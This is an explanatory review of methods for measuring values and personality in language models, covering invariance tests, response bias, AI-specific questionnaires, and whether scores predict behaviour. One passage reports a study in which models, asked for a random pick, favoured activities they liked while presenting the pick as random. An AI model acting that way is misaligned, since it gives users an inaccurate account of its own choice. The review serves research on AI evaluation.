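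The configural step requires only that the same items belong to the same traits in every group. If items about privacy and care form two clusters in one model family and a single cluster in another, the second family has no separate privacy score to compare. Passing this step lets researchers claim that the answers have the same structure in both groups.

The metric step also requires equal loadings. A unit of the trait then means the same thing in both groups, so an evaluator can compare differences and relationships, such as whether a new system prompt raises privacy more in P than in Q. The evaluator still can't compare average levels, because the intercepts may differ.

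The scalar step adds equal intercepts, which permits comparing averages, as in "family Q values privacy more than family P". (Some researchers add a strict step, with equal error variances.)

A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applies the usual rule that the index may fall by at most 0.01 at each step. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI across nine countries, once assuming that it measures a single trait and once assuming two:

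| | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Two traits | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.977 |

When the researchers assumed one trait, the index fell by 0.015 at the scalar step, so the countries' averages were not comparable. When they assumed two, it fell by 0.009, which was just small enough to pass. Both analyses used the same answers, so the conclusion depended on the assumed number of traits.

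A clear pass at the scalar step doesn't rule out a false difference between families. Suppose every loading is 0.8 and every intercept is 0.6 higher in family Q. The answers are then exactly the same as if Q's average trait level were 0.75 higher, and no test could tell the two apart. A habit of choosing high numbers has this effect when all the items point in the same direction. Including reversed items, which have negative loadings, solves the problem.

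### Finding the items that shifted

A failed invariance test doesn't show which items caused the failure. A single item has differential item functioning when respondents with the same trait level answer it differently because of their group. To detect this, researchers need anchor items, which work the same way in both groups and so put the groups on a common scale.

For example, an evaluator could fit an item response model to each family separately, setting each family's average trait level to zero. Suppose three anchor items are each 0.5 more difficult in family Q. Since the anchors work the same way in both families, models in Q must lean 0.5 units less towards privacy on average. If the item about patient records is 1.7 more difficult in Q, subtracting 0.5 leaves a shift of 1.2 that is specific to this item. If the item's discrimination is 1 and a model in P has a 50 percent chance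 of agreeing with it, a model in Q with the same trait level would have only a 23 percent chance.

If the anchors had shifted for a reason unrelated to privacy, the evaluator would report a difference in leaning that doesn't exist. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), a study of Black and White Americans, uses four anchors that its authors expected to be comparable across the groups. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) instead chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. Their method doesn't require a theory about the items, but it can't detect a shift that all the seemingly stable items share.

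Dhar and colleagues tested just over 100 open models on mathematics questions in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. After the correction for anchors, an average of 48.3 percent of the mathematics items and 31.8 percent of the knowledge items were significantly harder or easier in translation than in English. These items test ability, and translating them doesn't change the right answer. The difficulty of science questions varied less across languages than that of other subjects, so items about values may well shift more.

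Establishing differential item functioning requires adjusting for the trait the items measure, not just comparing raw answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' Chinese and English answers item by item but makes no such adjustment, so it does not call the differences differential item functioning. A model might really lean more towards privacy in Chinese, which would change its answers to many items even if the items were not faulty.

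### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues' personality inventory has nearly equal numbers of forward and reversed items. Meyer and colleagues describe each response as

response = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait term changes sign but the bias does not. Half the difference between the two averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

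trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, a model might average 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reversed ones. Its trait score is then 3.2, which is slightly anxious, and its bias is +1.0, which means it rates every statement one point too high. The forward items alone would suggest a trait score of 4.2 and the reversed items alone would suggest 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, so an evaluator could make this model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to use.

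Across many respondents, the correlation between the forward and reverse averages shows whether they differ mainly in trait or in bias. It is negative if the trait varies more and positive if the bias does. Meyer and colleagues compared the 56 models with 20,993 people:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
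| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. This formula gives the figures of 81 to 90 percent for models and 9 to 16 percent for people. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the correlations still run from +0.55 to +0.74, giving shares of about 78 to 87 percent. Leaving out reversed items that contain a negation, which language models often misread, also made little difference.

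A share of 90 percent can arise because models barely differ in the trait, as they might if developers all train for the same agreeable manner, so it doesn't mean that every model has a large bias. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had smaller biases than the open ones. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was roughly double that on openness and extraversion. The correlation between their forward and reverse averages was also weaker, though still positive. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models as a group. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were not significantly less biased.

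Response bias can also make a poor test look reliable. The usual reliability coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, rises when answers to different items correlate, whatever the reason. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for 29 instruments, including questionnaires and choices between lotteries. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, it was around zero or below. In models, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. This pattern held under ten combinations of context, answer method and option order.

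All 29 instruments measured personality or attitudes to risk, so extending the result to value surveys is an inference. It is a reasonable one where the surveys use similar rating scales, but the size of the effect could easily differ, since the models' bias was clearly larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones.

Dilemmas need a different check, because two courses of action have no midpoint and neither is the reverse of the other. *GYROval*, a test of cultural values that uses such dilemmas, omits Meyer and colleagues' measure for this reason. The nearest substitute is to swap the order of the options. The main run of *GYROval* kept the order fixed, and in 129 of the 141 items that a word-based classifier could sort, the option that counts towards the score comes second. A habit of picking the second option would therefore raise a model's score.

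### Why one correction does not fit every model

The direction of the bias varies between models, so subtracting a standard amount from every model's answers would not remove it. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was positive in some models and negative in others. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites.

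Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models. In English, the models seem to have been inclined to reject whichever statement the question put forward, the opposite of the human tendency to agree. Braun instead reports that they favoured the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement, but the published counts don't support this. In neutral questions such as "valid or void?", Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394. Asked whether it disagreed with that option, it should have answered "no" equally often, but did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Braun found an increase because the analysis compares these answers with the number of times the models had picked the second option, rather than the first.

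An evaluator therefore has to estimate the bias separately for each model and answer format.

### When the expected traits do not appear

The configural step often fails when researchers give human questionnaires to language models. In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues had three models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire while imitating different people. In human data, the items form five clusters, one for each "Big Five" trait, but none of the three models' answers reproduced these clusters.

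Those models are long out of date, but newer studies report similar failures. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families with items they had adapted for AI. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one trait. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) applied a short version of the questionnaire to conversational agents and found that the first of five factors mixed items from four different traits.

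In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and wellbeing. A single component explained 47.1 percent of the variance between models. Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. The team first reduced each questionnaire to its strongest factor, which may have made the shared component look larger. The item properties that human raters scored explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how items related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unclear.

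Reversed items cannot remove the effect of social desirability. A model that tends to present itself as calm will agree that it keeps its cool and deny that it worries. Its forward and reversed answers move in opposite directions, as they would if it had the trait, so Meyer and colleagues' method attributes them to the trait. Value questionnaires have the same weakness. If models' scores on privacy, care and honesty correlate above 0.9, the three scales are probably measuring the same tendency.

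### Tests designed for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that researchers should stop interpreting models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists chose and calibrated a test's items on a particular human population, and the same items may relate to different traits, or to none, in a language model.

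To illustrate this, they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the item but about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents the kind of test that Sühr and colleagues call for. The test's 300 items describe chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. Five factors emerged: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None correlated significantly with the Big Five after correction for multiple comparisons.

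The factors were nearly identical in two halves of the data, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this is weak evidence that the factors would appear in other models. Removing one developer's models at a time was a harder test, and at least 90 percent of the items stayed with their original factor. But in a formal test, the comparative fit index was only 0.53 to 0.65, far below the 0.90 that researchers often treat as borderline. Model rankings based on short scenarios were also unrelated to those based on direct statements about the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07. Writing items about AI avoids questions that make no sense for a chatbot, but the items still need their own invariance tests.

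Human constructs do hold in language models under some conditions. *GYROval* cites work by Rozen and colleagues, who recovered the human structure of values from language models' answers when they used certain prompts.

### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Surveys of people's values and attitudes often fail the scalar step too. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, loadings were generally equal for Black and White respondents, but intercepts differed in all four surveys. *GYROval* describes a long dispute about how much this matters. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues think the problem is overstated and that strict invariance is too restrictive a condition for comparing countries. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Welzel's index of emancipative values, which *GYROval* draws on, is one of the disputed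 measures. Sokolov found that only its "pro-choice" part was comparable across countries.

A failed test doesn't by itself justify discarding a comparison, because the distortion may be small. If one item in ten has an intercept that is 0.6 points too high in one group, the group's average score is off by 0.06. That hardly matters if the groups differ by 0.5 points, but it could account for most of a difference of 0.08. Keeping the comparison is harder to justify for language models, because a response bias affects every item. If all ten intercepts are 0.6 points too high, so is the average, and adding more items of the same kind won't help.

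*GYROval* takes a middle course by testing only whether models keep their rank order. The order of its 20 models was largely stable across topics and decision roles. The 11 models that also answered in Russian and at a second temperature largely kept their order under those conditions too. However, scores could shift by more than 20 percent of the scale. These results support ranking the models on the test instead of interpreting their scores in isolation. They don't show that the ranking reflects values, since a model that always leans towards the second option would also keep its place.

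### Partial invariance and other remedies

If only a few items work differently between groups, an evaluator can let those items' parameters differ and keep the others equal, an approach known as partial invariance. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), a survey in two languages, flagged two items that worked differently in the English version. Letting their parameters vary barely changed the other parameters. The paper advises anyone comparing the two versions to do this or drop the two items. Partial invariance requires enough unaffected items to anchor the comparison, so it can't correct a bias that affects every item.

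Another option is to test the expected structure in each group and keep only the groups where it fits. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) did this with countries as one of its two strategies. Evaluators could do the same with models, but their conclusions would then cover only the models they kept.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the rating scale on half of the items. This would take much less work than writing reversed statements, but nobody has tested it. Reversing the scale on every item did not remove the problem.

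A Q-sort avoids rating scales. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models put 140 moral statements in order of priority. The people placed the statements in nine columns from −4 to +4, with room for 8 in each outer column and 28 in the middle. The models ranked all 140, and a program sorted them into the same columns by rank. Every respondent therefore has the same average and spread, so a preference for high numbers or extreme answers cannot affect the result. But Q-sorts, like other rankings, can't show how much a respondent values the statements overall.

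Zheng and colleagues then compared how the statements related to each other in people and in models. At a temperature of zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking each time (an average correlation of 0.997), but its structure barely resembled the human one (0.065 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). GPT-5.1 was much less consistent (0.473), but its structure was closer to the human one (0.372). So a model can rank statements consistently without having a human-like structure. Q-sorts remove one kind of bias, but they are still sensitive to wording, since GPT-5.1's average rankings under different prompt wordings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.30.

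### What counts as the population

Two of the models in the Q-sort study, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each gave the same ranking every time, so Zheng and colleagues had no structure to compare for either model. They had derived the human structure from differences among 35 people, but each model's structure from differences among that model's ten repeats. A low match between a model's structure and the human one may partly reflect this difference in method.

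Invariance tests assume a population of respondents, but researchers disagree about what counts as the population when the respondents are language models. Meyer and colleagues treat each model as one person. This matches how evaluators compare models, but many models share an ancestor, so Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models may provide little more information than 49 independent respondents would. Other researchers treat a single model as a whole population and vary the persona, the temperature or the context. This produces as many answers as they want, but the variation may be unrelated to differences between models. In the GPT-4 experiment, 18 of the 60 items received the same answer in all 100 runs. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. The low loading of 0.25 doesn't show that open-mindedness fails to distinguish models.

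The structure across models can even be the reverse of the structure within each one. Suppose three models have average scores of 2, 3 and 4 on privacy and the same averages on care, because developers who train for one also train for the other. Across the models, the two values correlate at 1. Within each model, however, prompts that raise privacy by half a point may lower care by half a point, because the two often conflict. The correlation within every model is then −1. A factor analysis of the three averages would find one trait of general goodness, while an analysis of one model's answers would find a trade-off. (Robinson's regional and individual correlations differed for a similar reason.)

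A relationship between two measures within one model may not hold within another either. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt to obtain about 54 pairs of scores for each of 11 models. Each pair consisted of a score on an honesty questionnaire and a score on a task in the same conversation. The pooled correlation was +0.67, but the correlation within Claude 3.7 Sonnet was −0.73. A scale that works for comparing models therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it to track how one model changes from prompt to prompt.

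### Claims each step permits

For two model families, the results of the tests permit the following claims:

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Configural step fails | How the families answered particular items, without a shared trait score |
| Configural holds, metric fails | The same items belong together in both families |
| Metric holds, scalar fails | A change of prompt moves the trait more in one family than in the other |
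| Scalar holds, all items in one direction | The families differ on average in the trait, in response bias or in both |
| Scalar holds, with reversed items | The families differ on average in the trait as the test measures it |

Even if the last claim is true, the trait may be either a value such as privacy or a tendency to give admirable answers. Pairs of equally desirable statements, which Okada and colleagues used to measure personality, can help separate the two. If the scalar step fails because of a few items, an evaluator can free those items and still compare averages, but should name them and show how much freeing them changes the result.

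Most evaluators will not reach the scalar step, because a family of five or ten models is too small for a factor analysis. A hospital choosing between two models has only two respondents and can't test invariance at all. Evaluators can still include reversed statements, swap the options and calculate each model's bias, none of which requires a large sample.

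## Testing a value score against behaviour

Reversed statements, swapped options and bias estimates make comparisons of models' answers fairer, but they don't measure behaviour. A value score can be consistent and comparable across models yet be unrelated to what a model does when, for example, someone asks it for a patient's record. Psychologists call a score's ability to predict behaviour outside the test its predictive validity. To establish it, they measure that behaviour separately and check whether respondents with different scores behave differently.

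### Designing the test

Before looking at any results, an evaluator should name the behaviour the score is expected to predict and the direction of the effect. Testing sixteen values against seven behaviours gives 112 correlations, and about six would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, decided in advance how to grade one of their results. An effect in two of their five models would count as weak evidence that it generalises, in three as moderate, and in four or five as strong.

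The measure of behaviour must also be independent of the score. A model that fills in a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation may just be staying consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, if one language model labels both the value an action expresses and whether the action is harmful, its labelling habits alone can produce a correlation between the two.

A failed prediction means little if nothing could have changed the behaviour. The evaluator therefore needs a control, such as a direct instruction, that ought to change it. Noise in the two measures also limits how strongly they can correlate:

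largest expected correlation = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.99 and the ratings of behaviour have a reliability of 0.31, the highest expected correlation between them is 0.55, even if the underlying tendencies agree perfectly.

Finally, the score should predict single cases as well as averages. Suppose a model chooses privacy in 80 of 100 written dilemmas, then keeps the record private in 80 of 100 matching tasks inside the hospital's software. It may still have made the same choice in a dilemma and its matching task in as few as 60 of the 100 pairs. If its choices in the two settings were unrelated, they would agree in about 68 pairs.

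### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests whether a model does better work when good work brings about an outcome it prefers. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, first chose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to these choices, as in *Utility Engineering*, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent.

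*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, describes most of these preferences as sensible, such as valuing elephants over cockroaches. But the models also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. Every model wrote each entry twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They compared 8,400 pairs in both orders, and the majority decided.

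If preferences worked as incentives, the entry written for the preferred outcome should win clearly more than half the time. It won 51.2 percent. Three control comparisons used the same four tasks and the same kind of judging:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an instruction to make an effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
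| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction, which stressed how important the competition was, clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while preferred outcomes clearly improved it in none.

These controls rule out several explanations for the null result. The tasks left room for better work, and the judges noticed it. The models did worse work for harmful causes, so they did not ignore the promised outcome. Entries for preferred outcomes won no more often when the gap in utility was wider or when the models could reason before writing the essays. The models were not already doing their best, because entries for preferred outcomes did no better than those from the plain prompt, which the effort instruction had easily beaten. Any average advantage from a preferred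 outcome is probably below four percentage points, compared with almost 27 for the effort instruction.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way do not act as incentives, so misaligned ones are not necessarily a safety concern. The models' worse work for harmful causes complicates that conclusion. The researchers treat these causes as an outside cue because they chose them without measuring how each model ranked them. But a model would presumably rank a harmful cause very low, so its preferences may have made its work worse. The main comparison could easily miss such an effect, since even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives in three of the four domains.

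The experiment also lacks a promised reward that is known to improve the work. The effort and role prompts were instructions about how hard to try or whom to imitate, not rewards. If developers train a model to do its best on every ordinary request, a reward may not improve its essays, whatever the model prefers. The study left out the most capable models because of their cost.

### Advice, refusals and random picks

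Preferences predict behaviour better when the behaviour is a choice. Slama and colleagues asked five unnamed models from two developers to compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to support. The rankings by preference and by advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

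This is a lenient test, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. A model that only knew which recipients have a good reputation would answer both the same way. It would be stronger evidence if two models that rank a recipient differently also gave correspondingly different advice about it.

Refusing to answer is less like stating a preference than recommending a recipient is. Slama and colleagues therefore repeated the donation questions without the prompts they had used to prevent refusals, and counted how many attempts each model needed before it gave a recommendation. All five models refused more often when the recipients ranked low in their preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The preferences may not have caused the refusals, since a controversial recipient could both rank low and trigger a trained refusal.

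The link mostly disappeared when the models had a task to do. In a reading test, correct answers earned money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. Longer tasks with software tools showed no significant effect, but with only ten recipients per model, they could have missed a small one.

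Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that a model's preferences can affect its choice even when the user wants a random one. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who wanted a tiebreaker asked the models to pick randomly between two activities. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they liked, usually while presenting the pick as random.

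So a model's preferences seem to show mainly in which of several acceptable answers it gives, and much less in how well it does a task. But in an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Predicting risky behaviour

Chiu and colleagues propose their value rankings as an early warning of dangerous conduct. They first looked for risky behaviour inside their own dilemmas, using the relative risk:

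RR = P(risky action, if the chosen action carries the value) / P(risky action, if it does not)

The relative risk of power seeking was 0.22 for truthfulness and 2.89 for creativity. Care was associated with more privacy violations (relative risk 1.98) and more deception (1.69).

These figures are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same actions for both values and risks. Suppose that 5 percent of the actions labelled "truthfulness" are also labelled "power seeking", compared with 22.5 percent of the other actions. A model that chose at random in every dilemma would then also have an expected relative risk of 0.22.

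HarmBench is a more independent test because it measures whether models resist requests for help with misuse such as cybercrime or biological weapons, which the dilemmas do not cover. Chiu and colleagues correlated the published HarmBench scores of 28 models with their Elo ratings for each value. Models with higher ratings for privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer, while those with higher ratings for care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) and sustainability (−0.55) tended to be less safe.

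Six of the 16 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. This is modest evidence that the ratings are related to how models behave elsewhere. But with only 28 models, the 95 percent interval for the privacy correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.74, and it should be wider because some of the models are related. Some of the negative correlations may be by-products of the positive ones, because the scores are ipsative, meaning that a higher score on one value lowers the scores on others. A cautious developer might also train its models both to protect privacy and to refuse harmful requests, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other.

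### A questionnaire written for language models

A human personality test may fail to predict what a chatbot does because its concepts are human ones. Contreras avoided this problem by using the questionnaire about chatbot habits described in the previous section. The 25 models answered it and also replied five times to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for restaurant recommendations. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the questionnaire's five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

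The people and the judges broadly agreed on how the models differ, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of only 0.09 with the people's ratings (95 percent interval: −0.07 to 0.18).

Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, with a ceiling of about 0.78, but its correlation was −0.14, so noisy ratings don't explain the failure. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, or 71 percent of its ceiling, but its interval included zero. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

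The language-model judges agreed with people more closely on models' average scores than on single replies. On the 300 replies that people had also rated, the correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single replies, depending on the trait, and from 0.38 to 0.78 for each model's average. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare how guarded two models are, but not to determine whether a particular reply is guarded. These correlations may be somewhat too high, because Contreras selected the replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores.

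Language-model judges can also make a questionnaire look valid when it isn't. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. An evaluator who relied only on the judges would have concluded that the questionnaire measures responsiveness accurately.

### Questionnaires compared with replies and choices

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, gave eight open models two versions of a human values questionnaire. They also measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to real users' queries, where each reply expressed some value. The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on the replies had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ranking from each questionnaire.

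Items about the same value drew similar answers on the questionnaire. In six of the eight models, the value an item measured explained more than half of the variation in answers, compared with 23 percent for a random grouping. In the replies, the value explained 2 to 7 percent of the variation, compared with 4 percent for a random grouping.

The probability of a reply is an imperfect measure of a value, so this result may not show that the models lack stable values for a questionnaire to measure. A long reply is usually less probable than a short one, and the paper's formula does not adjust for length, so values that happened to have shorter replies would rank higher.

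*Knowing But Not Doing* compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The value profiles from the two tests correlated at 0.32 for ten models. The same comparison gave 0.41 for 47 people, so the gap is not unique to language models. Because each profile covers just ten values, the confidence interval around 0.32 is wide, running from about −0.4 to 0.8.

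The scenario profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, and the models' average profile correlated with the people's average at 0.99. Perhaps some options were better advice than others. If so, a model's own priorities would have little effect on its choices, and a questionnaire could do little to predict those choices.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores related to each other much as they do in people. For example, sexism and racism correlated at 0.47. But models that scored as less sexist tended to use more stereotyped language in reference letters, and models that scored as less racist tended to recommend better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. A developer who chose models by their test scores would therefore have tended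 to pick ones that behaved worse on these tasks.

Model size may explain part of the reversal. Within a family, larger models tended to do better on the racism test and worse on the housing task. A correlation across models of different sizes would then be negative even if the test score had no influence on the recommendations.

### What the gaps show

A gap between score and behaviour may mean that the model has no stable value, that the questionnaire fails to measure it, or that the behaviour depends on something else. A second measure of the behaviour helps distinguish these explanations. People and judges agreed fairly well about which of the 25 models are guarded, so the models differ in a stable way that the questionnaire doesn't measure. If their ratings had also been unrelated to each other, it would have been more plausible that there was no such trait to measure.

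The failure could arise partly because questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Jung and colleagues point out that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" makes the test's subject obvious and may trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not. Song and colleagues likewise found that questionnaire items contain clues to the value being measured, which a model can use to give consistent or admirable answers.

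The choice of which behaviour to test matters just as much. Slama and colleagues would have found little sign that preferences affect behaviour if they had tested only reading accuracy, and an almost perfect link if they had tested only donation advice.

An evaluator can also choose a situation where fewer things besides values affect behaviour. Abels and colleagues used models' answers to questions about preferences to predict the outcomes of economic games, but only in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about the model's own payoff, and poor planning cannot explain the errors.

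The evidence that questionnaires measure models' values poorly is stronger than the evidence that models lack values. Self-descriptions failed to predict what models did in several studies of different models and behaviours, while preferences inferred from choices predicted at least some later choices. No study has tested enough kinds of behaviour to show that a model lacks a value altogether.

### Claims a behavioural test permits

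A successful prediction supports a claim only about the behaviour, models and setting tested. For example, if five models' preferences predicted their donation advice in separate conversations, that wouldn't show that preferences guide everything those models do. A correlation across models can help a developer choose between them, but it doesn't show that training a model to put more weight on privacy would make it safer. To find out, someone has to change that weight in one model and measure its behaviour again.

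If the score doesn't predict behaviour but a control did change it, the evaluator can state how large an effect the data rule out. For the writing tasks, the evaluator can conclude only that preferred outcomes improved the work by a few points at most, if at all.

A forecast about single cases must be tested on single cases. A hospital could put 100 written dilemmas about patient records to a model, then have it handle the same cases in the hospital's own software, using invented records. If the model's written answers matched what it did in 95 of the cases, including most of those where it shared the record, written answers would be an easy way to screen further cases of the same kind. The hospital would have to repeat the comparison after any change to the model or its instructions.
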